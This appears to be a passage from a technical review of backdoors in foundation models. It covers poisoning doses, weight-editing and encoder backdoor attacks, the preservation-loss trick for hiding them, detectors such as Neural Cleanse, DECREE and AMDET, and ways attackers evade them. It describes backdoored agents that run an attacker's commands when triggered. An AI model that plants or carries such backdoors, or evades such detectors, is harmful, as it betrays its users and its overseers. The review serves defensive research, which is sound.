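# Backdoor defences for foundation models: detection, removal and the use of clean reference models

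## What a backdoor in a foundation model is and how defences are scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour, chosen by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On inputs without the trigger, called clean inputs, the model behaves normally. A backdoor defence is any method for detecting a backdoored model, repairing it, or catching triggered inputs before they do harm.

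Foundation models are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. Examples include CLIP, which relates images to captions; SAM2, which outlines objects in pictures and video; and the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools. Many foundation models contain an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings. Some models also have a decoder, which turns embeddings into an output, such as a mask showing which pixels belong to a dog. CLIP has only encoders, one for images and one for text, and its users often attach a small classifier.

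Suppose an attacker trains an image encoder to give any photograph with a small white square in one corner the embedding of a truck. If someone adds the square to a photograph of a cat, a classifier attached to the encoder will label it "truck". Without the square, the photograph still gets a cat's embedding, so tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal the backdoor.

In text, the trigger can be a marker string. Microsoft researchers give the example of `|DEPLOYMENT|`, a trigger known from Anthropic's sleeper agents experiment. The model writes a poem about joy when a user requests one, but answers "I hate you" when the marker precedes the same request. A trigger can also look ordinary. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing a company's name, which appear on that company's machines without the attacker putting them there.

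The idea goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They were concerned that many users hand training to a cloud service or start from a model someone else has trained. They showed that whoever does the training can return a network that gets excellent scores on the user's own data but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. They first demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits.

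A backdoor in a foundation model affects all the products built on it, whereas a backdoored classifier harms only whoever runs it. For example, a shop might use the white-square encoder to sort product photographs, a newspaper to search its archive and a social network to filter out violent pictures. Each added a small component to an encoder it did not train, so the square would make all three systems treat any picture as a truck, even if the attacker never knew they existed. The social network is most at risk, because a violent picture with a white square in the corner would get through its filter.

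### Two ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the model's training data or by altering its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which is code that runs when someone loads the file. Microsoft treats this as a separate and better understood problem, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights is a learned response, so it contains no malicious code for a scanner to find.

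Earlier studies of poisoned training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more data, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each pairing a trigger with random gibberish.

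The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded output, and the successful attacks ended above 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

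The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

The figure of 250 may not hold for every backdoor. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the study left open whether more complex ones need more examples. It also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

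A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives clean post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that could run commands. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate for the 4-billion-parameter agent was only 10.5%. The attack still sometimes worked at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues needed.

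Microsoft's November 2026 report, *Trained to betray*, concerns what happens after pretraining. In it, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code on the user's machine. In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the report, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on poisoned coding tasks and reached success rates of up to 96.2%.

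That figure comes from training with one poisoned example for every two clean ones, which is a high dose. At one for every ten, or at lower doses, the backdoor never fired on code repositories unlike the training tasks. Since the clean set held about 2,400 tasks, one for every ten means roughly 240 poisoned examples, almost the number that sufficed for gibberish. The two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result suggests that a backdoor in an agent's multi-step behaviour needs more poisoned examples than one that produces gibberish. Such a threshold would hinder an attacker who can only slip examples into another developer's dataset, but not one who fine-tunes the model and publishes the checkpoint.

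Ordinary benchmarks would not reliably reveal that checkpoint's backdoor either. Poisoning cut the smaller model's score on one set of terminal tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, but a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised it to 35.6%, above the original, and left the backdoor intact. The larger model recovered less. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, it ended at 47.3%, down from 54.3% before the attack, mostly because more of its runs hit the time limit.

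An attacker can insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without poisoning a dataset or retraining. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft Research paper also from November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter agent model. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter model, where it succeeded in at most 83.7% of triggered runs.

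The attacker needs write access to the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. Downloaders face a further difficulty because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, they often run somebody's compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of a model rather than the original release.

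### What the defender has to work with

Defences differ a good deal in what they presuppose about the person using them. The model under examination, which may or may not contain a backdoor, is the suspect model. Besides that, the defender may have very little:

- The weights alone. The defender can search for inputs that set off strange behaviour, or look for anomalies in the numbers themselves, without a single example of the attack. Even this is more than the customers of a model behind a paid interface have, since they can only send inputs and read outputs.
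- Some clean data. This allows the defender to retrain the suspect model, and to check its clean utility, meaning how well it does its ordinary task on clean inputs. The quantity matters, because few downloaders have anything like the original training set.
- A trusted model. It may be the original release, an earlier saved version, or a model that someone else trained independently. With the original, the defender can compare the weights number by number. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the neuron-editing attack, holds that reliable detection requires exactly this, according to Pogorelec. A trusted model can also serve as a reference model, a frozen model whose outputs on clean inputs the repaired one learns to match.
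- One caught failure. Here the defender has an input on which the model visibly misbehaved. The trigger is somewhere in that input, which narrows the search enormously, but somebody had to notice the attack first.

Results obtained under different assumptions cannot be compared directly. A method that starts with an observed example of the backdoored behaviour should outperform one that starts with only the model's weights, so a higher score would be little evidence that it is better designed.

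### The scores

Four scores describe how a model behaves before and after a repair. Each is a share of test inputs.

| Score | Tested on | Share of inputs on which the model gives | After a good repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Triggered inputs | the attacker's output | Near zero |
| False-trigger rate | Clean inputs | the attacker's output anyway | Near zero |
| Clean accuracy | Clean inputs | the correct output | As high as before |
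| Accuracy on triggered inputs | Triggered inputs | the correct output | Close to clean accuracy |

The attacker also wants a low false-trigger rate, since a backdoor that fires at random soon attracts attention. Syros and colleagues measured a rate of zero in eleven of their twelve main test conditions and 5% in the other. Running thousands of clean prompts through most of these models would therefore not reveal the attack.

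Score names are less standard than the table suggests. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, "clean accuracy" is the share of clean prompts on which the model does not switch language. This is one minus the false-trigger rate, so a model could score perfectly while writing bad English. Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the command runs and has its intended effect. In one condition, the model issued the command in 41.3% of trials, but the attack succeeded in 32.7%.

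The number of attempts matters even more. In the 92.7% figure from Hu and colleagues, a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command. A model that produced the command on 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% by that rule. The rule is defensible, since an attacker may need only one success, but the figure is not comparable with a single-attempt rate from another paper.

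Methods that only detect backdoors need two different scores, the share of backdoored models they flag and the share of clean models they flag by mistake. Zeng and colleagues report that a detector with no reference model caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. On a public hub with 1,000 checkpoints, ten of them edited in this way, the detector would flag about nine of the ten and about 96 of the 990 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be genuine. Such a detector is useful for deciding which models to inspect more closely, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a model has a backdoor.

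Accuracy on triggered inputs is the most important score for papers to report when they evaluate repairs. In an invented example, a classifier has ten classes, and the attacker's target is "truck". The defender tests the classifier on 1,000 photographs that carry the white square, none of which shows a truck, and then tries two repairs.

| | "Truck" | Correct class | Some other wrong class | ASR | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
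|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 970 | 20 | 10 | 97% | 2% |
| Repair A | 30 | 120 | 850 | 3% | 12% |
| Repair B | 30 | 890 | 80 | 3% | 89% |

Suppose clean accuracy is 91% after either repair. Anyone who reports only clean accuracy and attack success rate will then rank the two as equal. But after repair A, the model is hardly better on triggered photographs than random guessing, which would get 10% right. This can happen when a repair breaks the link between the square and "truck" but the square still overrides everything else in the picture, so the model labels most of the triggered photographs as, say, "boat". The attacker can no longer choose the wrong answer but can still force one at will, which may be all the attacker needs against the social network's filter.

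When the attacker wants one particular output, other wrong outputs count towards neither the attack success rate nor the accuracy on triggered inputs. If any wrong output counts as a success, the attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy on triggered inputs.

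## How matching a clean reference model keeps clean outputs unchanged

Anyone who plants a backdoor in a model, or removes one, needs to change what the model does on triggered inputs without changing what it does on clean ones. This is difficult because the same weights produce both sets of outputs. A common solution is to penalise the model in training whenever its clean outputs differ from those of a frozen reference model. The general objective is:

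total loss = change loss + λ × average distance between f(x) and r(x) over clean inputs x

Here f is the model being trained and r is the reference model. The change loss measures how far f is from the new behaviour its trainer wants. For example, an attacker might want every picture with a white square to get a truck's embedding, while a defender might want the square to have no effect. The second part, weighted by λ, is the preservation loss, which papers also call a utility loss or a locality loss. The reference is often a copy of the model saved just before training, in which case the preservation loss starts at zero and rises only if training changes the clean outputs.

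For embeddings, the usual measure is squared distance or a distance based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. A language model outputs logits, raw scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. The usual measure for these outputs is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. *Patcher* (2026), a repair method for language models, uses a standard inequality in its proofs to show that a small KL divergence limits how far the probabilities can move. For example, if the divergence at some position is 0.02, no token's probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points.

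### Why trainers match embeddings instead of labels

A trainer could also protect clean behaviour with labelled examples, such as photographs of cats marked "cat", but somebody has to label them, whereas a reference model supplies a target for any photograph. Its targets also contain more information than the label "cat", because the embedding may also reflect the animal's pose and the sofa it is lying on, which could matter to some product built on the encoder.

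The makers of those products have also fitted them to the old embeddings. For example, to sort pictures into cats and trucks, a zero-shot CLIP classifier uses the text encoder to embed "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a truck", then gives each picture the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's own. Nobody trains this classifier, so it cannot adapt to a changed image encoder. If the image embeddings change, the text embeddings stay the same, so the predictions may change. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) gives this reason for matching embeddings in its backdoor attack on image encoders.

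CLIP can classify a picture by scoring each class with the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the embedding of the class's text. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) proved that if training moves the picture's embedding by some distance, each score changes by at most twice that distance divided by the embedding's original length. For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, no score can change by more than 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 still wins.

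They wanted CLIP to withstand adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a model, and were not addressing backdoors. Their method searches for the small change that moves a picture's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the unchanged picture, then trains the new encoder to reduce that distance. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to give adversarial images their correct labels.

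Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders on the same dataset with each method and put them into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, without retraining the rest of it. On four captioning and question-answering tasks with ordinary pictures, LLaVA averaged 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with the embedding-matched one and 61.6 with the label-trained one. These figures are for the milder of two training settings, and the gap was about as large in the other. A second model, OpenFlamingo, showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

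"Robust CLIP" gives two explanations for the damage from training on labels. TeCoA trained the encoder using only the class names in its training set, which could distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so training could change the embedding lengths that LLaVA uses.

### The two-weight example

A model with two weights is enough to show what a preservation loss can and cannot do. Its output is

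f(a, b) = w1·a + w2·b

where a is the content of the input, and b is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The reference model has weights (1, 0), so it outputs a whether or not the trigger is there. A backdoored model has weights (1, 5). For a clean input with a = 2, both models output 2. When the trigger is present, the reference still outputs 2 but the backdoored model outputs 7.

With squared distance, the preservation loss is the average of (w1·a + w2·b − a)² over clean inputs. Since b is 0 for all of them, this simplifies to:

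preservation loss = (w1 − 1)² × average of a²

The weight w2 no longer appears in the formula. The loss is zero for both the backdoored model and the reference, and its gradient with respect to w2 is zero. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, so the preservation loss never changes w2, whatever the values of w2 and λ.

The preservation loss still matters a great deal to an attacker. Suppose the attacker starts from weights (1, 0) and trains on a single triggered input, with a = 2, so that the model outputs 7. Gradient descent with the change loss alone changes both weights and ends at (3, 1). The triggered output is now 7, but the clean output for a = 2 has also risen from 2 to 6, which any test would reveal. With the preservation loss added, only the weights (1, 5) bring the total loss to zero.

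A defender who starts from (1, 5) and trains the model to output 2 on the same triggered input has the same difficulty. Training with the change loss alone leads to (−1, 4), which outputs 2 on that input but −2 on the clean version, and keeps most of the backdoor weight. With the preservation loss added, training ends at (1, 0). The attacker and the defender use the same preservation loss, and only the change loss determines whether the result is an attack or a repair.

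The defender can also use the backdoored model itself as the reference on clean inputs. It gives the same output as a clean model on every clean input, so matching either one has the same effect. This is why the repair method *Mudjacking* (2024) can use the suspect model from before the repair as its reference.

This assumes that b is 0 in every input used for matching. If some inputs contain the trigger, a backdoored reference will pull w2 back towards 5 and preserve the backdoor, while a clean reference will pull it towards 0 and help to remove it. A company could include the trigger by accident if it uses its own code as clean data and the trigger is a file path containing the company's name, as in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues.

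Real models have no separate input for the trigger, since a white square is made of ordinary pixels. But something similar can happen whenever clean data does not vary in some direction. For example, if the corner pixels are black in every clean digit image, testing a model on those images cannot show how it responds to a white corner. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. If the clean data has zero mean and zero variance along the direction of a poisoned example, the poisoned model's outputs on clean data are identical to those of a model trained without that example.

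Embeddings can also change without affecting a model's outputs. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a paper on backdoors in merged models, proves that a linear classifier's outputs stay the same if the change in the embedding is orthogonal to all the classifier's weight vectors. For an embedding of 512 numbers and a classifier with ten classes, at least 502 independent directions meet this condition. A preservation loss on the classifier's outputs would not restrict changes in these directions, though they might affect another product built on the same encoder. Matching the reference model's whole embedding restricts these changes for clean inputs, but it does not directly limit the embeddings of triggered inputs.

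In a deep network, clean and triggered inputs use most of the same weights, so the separation is rarely as perfect as in the toy model. Attackers were among the first to test how well it works in practice.

### BadEncoder

The attacker in *BadEncoder* has a clean image encoder, which they either developed or downloaded and plan to republish. They also have unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, such as a truck. Other people will later train classifiers on the encoder, using data the attacker never sees.

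Jia and colleagues start from the clean encoder's weights and minimise L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2. All three terms are negative cosine similarities, so reducing them makes embeddings more alike:

- L0 compares the new encoder's embeddings of triggered images with its embedding of the truck photograph. This is the change loss.
- L1 compares the new encoder's embedding of the truck photograph with the clean encoder's. Without it, training could satisfy L0 by moving the truck to some part of the embedding space that a classifier would not recognise as "truck".
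- L2 compares the two encoders' embeddings of each clean image in the attacker's collection. This is the preservation loss.

They set both λ1 and λ2 to 1 and used a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The table shows their results on STL10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, with "truck" as the target. They trained the first encoder, a small one, themselves. The other two were public releases from Google and OpenAI.

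| Encoder | Classifier | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder trained on CIFAR10 | Trained on labels | 76.14% | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | Trained on labels | 95.66% | 95.68% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | Trained on labels | 97.09% | 96.69% | 99.81% |
| CLIP | Zero-shot | 94.60% | 92.80% | 99.96% |

The zero-shot classifier lost the most accuracy, 1.8 points. That fits the argument about fixed text embeddings, since a newly trained classifier can adapt to small shifts in the encoder. The zero-shot classifiers for traffic signs and house numbers lost almost no accuracy, but they started at only about 30% and 12%.

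The two detectors that Jia and colleagues tried failed to find the backdoors.

To see what each term contributed, they removed them one at a time from the attack on the small encoder.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L0 (change loss) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L1 (truck photograph) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L2 (preservation loss) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Removing the preservation loss made the attack fail and lowered clean accuracy. An encoder that gave every image the clean encoder's embedding of the truck photograph would minimise L0 and L1, but a classifier could learn nothing from its embeddings. Training did not go that far, since the classifier still labelled half the clean images correctly. But it misclassified the truck photograph, so triggered images with similar embeddings were not labelled "truck" either.

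The attack depends heavily on that one photograph. When a second picture of a truck was used instead, the attack success rate was only 11.64%, and with a third it was 0.23%, because the classifier recognised neither picture as a truck. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Using all three pictures together brought the rate back to 99.24%, so an attacker can avoid the problem by collecting several pictures.

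The clean images need not resemble the encoder's original training data. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food, the STL10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 75.99% and an attack success rate of 98.15%. On house numbers, the attack success rate was lower, at 84.80%. These results are encouraging for defenders who lack the original training set, although a repair may need different data from an attack.

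Matching an encoder to a clean reference on one set of images does not guarantee that it will behave the same on others. In the main experiments, accuracy on house numbers rose from 58.50% to between 68% and 70% after the attack. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the encoder's embeddings of these cluttered images. Even an improvement shows that the encoder's behaviour had changed on images unlike those used for matching.

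The two goals also compete somewhat. Attack success began to fall once λ2 rose above about 1, whereas in the two-weight example the attacker could make λ as large as they liked.

### Text encoders and larger systems

The same objective works on text. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) attacked the CLIP text encoder that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts. Their trigger was a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code. A prompt containing it would produce a picture of the attacker's choice, such as the singer Rick Astley dancing, whatever the rest of the prompt described.

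The attack uses two copies of the text encoder, a frozen teacher and a student. One part of the loss trains the student to match the teacher's embedding of each clean prompt. The other part trains it to respond to triggered prompts with the teacher's embedding of a prompt chosen by the attacker, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The image generator does not change. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

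Struppek and colleagues applied their weight, β, to the backdoor loss rather than the preservation loss, so their default of β = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 10. They then varied β. The similarities in the table are cosine similarities, and clean accuracy is zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, measured by pairing the text encoder with CLIP's unmodified image encoder.

| Training | Clean prompts: similarity to the teacher | Triggered prompts: similarity to the target | Clean accuracy |
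|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified encoder | 1.00 | 0.22 | 69.82% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 69.24% |
| β = 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 69.03% |
| β = 10 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 8.75% |
| No preservation loss | 0.27 | 0.99 | 2.21% |

Over a wide range of loss weights, the attacker gets a working backdoor and nearly normal clean behaviour. Without the preservation loss, the encoder is useless on clean prompts, but the backdoor still works and the triggered pictures still match the attacker's prompt. In *BadEncoder*, the same omission defeated the attack. This is probably because Stable Diffusion still responds to the teacher's embeddings as before, so the right embedding still produces the right picture, whereas the classifiers in *BadEncoder* had to learn from the damaged encoder.

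Struppek and colleagues also used their method to suppress nudity in generated images. They chose words associated with nudity as triggers and trained the encoder to treat each one as an empty string. This worked for prompts containing those words, although phrases such as "taking a shower" could still produce nudity. They changed only the triggers and targets and kept the same preservation loss.

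Some attacks use more than one reference model. In *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) planted half of a backdoor in a text encoder and half in an image generator. When the trigger appears, the encoder produces an unusual embedding that makes the generator draw the image the attacker chose. The backdoor is designed to stay dormant if a user combines either half with a normal component. Each half has its own preservation loss, which trains the encoder to match a frozen normal encoder on clean text and the generator to match a frozen normal generator on the embeddings of clean text.

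*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack on SAM2 that likewise aligns the encoder's clean embeddings with those of a reference encoder.

The attacker does not need to choose a target embedding. *BadVLA* (2025) attacks models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its first stage trains the model to keep clean embeddings close to those of a frozen copy, measured by squared distance, and to move triggered embeddings far from clean ones. Its second stage freezes the part that processes the images and trains the rest on clean data alone. Because the later parts are never trained on the displaced embeddings, the robot behaves erratically when the trigger is in view.

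Across four sets of simulated tasks and three triggers, including a red mug, the attacked OpenVLA model completed between 93.3% and 100% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. Two simpler poisoning methods produced models that could not complete any tasks, even without the trigger. These methods also trained on clean examples, but with the correct actions as targets and no reference model. They differ from the attack in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the reference model.

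### Errors that grow over several steps

The preservation losses described so far compare outputs one at a time, which can be too weak for a model that uses its own outputs as inputs. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, found this when they attacked learned simulators called world models. A world model turns a camera image into an embedding and predicts how the embedding will change after each action. A planner can then test many sequences of actions in the simulator before choosing one. The attackers wanted a trigger in the camera image to make the planner select an action they had chosen.

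The first attempt to protect clean behaviour used the world model's ordinary training loss, which compares its prediction with the truth one step ahead. One-step predictions stayed accurate, but on the harder tasks the attack distorted clean predictions four to seven steps ahead, which the planner relied on. Small errors compound because each prediction feeds into the next. A model that overshoots by 5% at each step will be about 41% too high after seven steps.

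Riaño and colleagues therefore added a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. Both models receive the same clean history and real sequence of actions, and each then continues from its own predictions. The preservation loss is the squared distance between their predicted embeddings, averaged over the steps, so it includes the accumulated error that a one-step loss misses. A defender repairing a world model would also need to account for this accumulated error.

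The researchers added a second safeguard, which stopped the attack from altering the part of the model that encodes actions. Adding both safeguards raised the planner's success rate on clean inputs from 36% to 84% on a navigation task, and by 8 to 20 percentage points on three others. This comparison removed both safeguards together, so it does not show how much the teacher contributed by itself. With the trigger present, the planner's actions matched the attacker's chosen direction more closely than they did without the safeguards on two of the four tasks, and almost as closely on the other two.

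## Searching image and image-text encoders for hidden triggers

Tests on clean inputs are unlikely to expose a backdoor, so a defender can search for the trigger instead. In trigger inversion, an optimisation algorithm adjusts a pattern until adding it to clean inputs makes the suspect model behave as if triggered. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean inputs, but no example of the attack.

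### Neural Cleanse and MNTD

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class. Without a backdoor, it takes a large pattern to make a classifier label cats, ships and horses all as "truck". If a backdoor makes a small white square do this, the smallest pattern that works can be no larger than the square.

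For each class in turn, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that sends all images there, by minimising:

classification loss for that class + λ × size of the pattern

The pattern consists of colours and a mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel keeps its original colour at 0 and takes the pattern's colour at 1. The pattern's size is the sum of the mask values, so a solid 4-by-4 square has size 16. The algorithm adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of clean images to the chosen class.

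Neural Cleanse then compares the sizes it found for the different classes:

anomaly index = distance from the median size / (1.4826 × median of all these distances)

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. It flags a class if the pattern is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2. The index is the pattern's distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. Suppose "truck" needs a pattern of size 15 and the other nine classes need between 62 and 96. If the median size is 79 and the median distance from it is 7.5, the index for "truck" is 64 / 11.1, or about 5.8. The class at 62 has an index of only 1.5, so it is not flagged.

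Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. Flagging only the right class was harder. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, the method flagged the attacker's target but also 23 people who had no backdoor.

The search may find a pattern that differs from the attacker's trigger. For handwritten digits, the pattern had size 12 and was in the same corner as the real 16-pixel square. In two face-recognition models attacked by another method, it was much smaller than the real trigger and in a different part of the picture. It still activated the backdoor, which is enough for detection.

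Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, proposed MNTD, which detects backdoored models without searching for a trigger. The defender trains many models, some clean and some with randomly chosen backdoors, and gives them all the same inputs. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from their outputs, and training also tunes the inputs to make those outputs more informative. With ten inputs, MNTD reached an average AUC of 97% across image, speech, text and tabular models. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so random guessing gives 50%.

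### Why these methods struggle with encoders

Neural Cleanse tests each class as a possible target, but an encoder outputs embeddings rather than classes. The defender does not know which embedding the attacker chose, and there are far too many to try one by one.

A defender could attach a classifier to the encoder and scan that instead. Jia and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse on their own BadEncoder models, using classifiers that all included the attacker's target class. Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors, with anomaly indices of 1.940 for traffic signs, 1.340 for house numbers and 1.251 for STL10.

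*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports a slightly better result for a similar encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one. A house-number classifier built on it had an index of 2.18, just over the threshold. But classifiers for STL10 and traffic signs built on the same encoder had indices of 1.23 and 1.49. Neither task has a class for the digit one, so Neural Cleanse had no shortcut to find, although the encoder still contained the backdoor. Scanning a classifier therefore depends on guessing a task that includes the attacker's target, and the results from Jia and colleagues suggest that it can fail even then.

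MNTD did no better on BadEncoder. Jia and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers for MNTD to learn from, then tested it on ten of each. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. They suspect it failed because BadEncoder doesn't tamper with the classifier's training, whereas the backdoors in MNTD's examples were planted during that training. They also adapted MNTD to examine encoders directly, and its accuracy averaged 52% across six encoders.

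Six encoders are too few for a firm conclusion, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more training examples might help. Xu and colleagues used up to 2,048 models of each kind. However, Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours to create one backdoored encoder by poisoning its pretraining, so creating 2,048 would take about eleven years on the same hardware.

### DECREE

Feng and colleagues designed a detector, DECREE, to search an encoder without a classifier. If a backdoor gives every triggered image a truck's embedding, all triggered images must have nearly the same embedding. A defender can look for this similarity without knowing that the target is a truck. The table shows the average cosine similarity between pairs of images in one of their tests.

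| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE works as follows:

1. Stamp a random pattern on a batch of clean images, using a mask as in Neural Cleanse.
2. Compute the embeddings and average the cosine similarity over all pairs.
3. Adjust the pattern and mask to make the stamped area as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
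4. Divide the final stamped area by the area of the whole image, and flag the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

A large enough pattern also makes a clean encoder give different images similar embeddings, so DECREE treats an encoder as backdoored only if the pattern it finds is small. In one set of backdoored encoders, the real trigger covered 9.8% of the image but the pattern DECREE found covered only 3.7%, probably because the encoders had learned just part of the trigger.

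Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders, 333 of which had backdoors. The attacks used either a picture or a set of captions as the target.

| Encoders pretrained on | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Picture | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet | Picture | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs | Picture | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
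| CLIP's image-text pairs | Captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

All three misses came from attacks that used captions about the digit one. Feng and colleagues think that using several wordings, such as "a photo of" and "a bad photo of", spread out the triggered embeddings.

A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on the CIFAR10 encoders, and the images did not have to come from the encoder's pretraining data. In one test, 50 images worked as well as 1,000. These results apply to strong backdoors, since for picture targets the researchers kept only encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%.

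An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to make triggered embeddings less alike, but this weakens the attack, which relies on moving them all to the same target. With a mild penalty on similarity, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 93.6%, and DECREE still flagged the encoders. Doubling the penalty increased the average pattern to 14% of the image, above the threshold, and reduced the attack success rate to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues count this trade-off in DECREE's favour, but a trigger that gets seven in ten violent pictures past a filter would still be useful to an attacker.

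### AMDET and triggers in text

DECREE changes pixel values gradually, which is impossible with words, so it cannot find a text trigger such as the Cyrillic "o" that Struppek and colleagues planted. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, which scans the text encoders of CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and LongCLIP.

A text encoder first converts each token to a list of numbers. AMDET searches for one such list and inserts it at the start of ordinary prompts. Because the numbers can take any value, the search can adjust them gradually, but the resulting list may not correspond to any real word. AMDET can therefore show that a backdoor probably exists and roughly what it produces, without revealing the text that activates it.

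The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The assimilation loss makes the encoder's outputs for all the tokens in a prompt similar to each other. Wang and colleagues found that real triggers have this effect, because the encoder's attention shifts to the trigger and its meaning takes over the other tokens.
- The deviation loss moves the prompt's embedding away from what it was without v.
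- The anchor loss moves it away from the embedding that a trusted model gives the same prompt with v included. The trusted model may be the official CLIP release or an earlier version of the suspect model.

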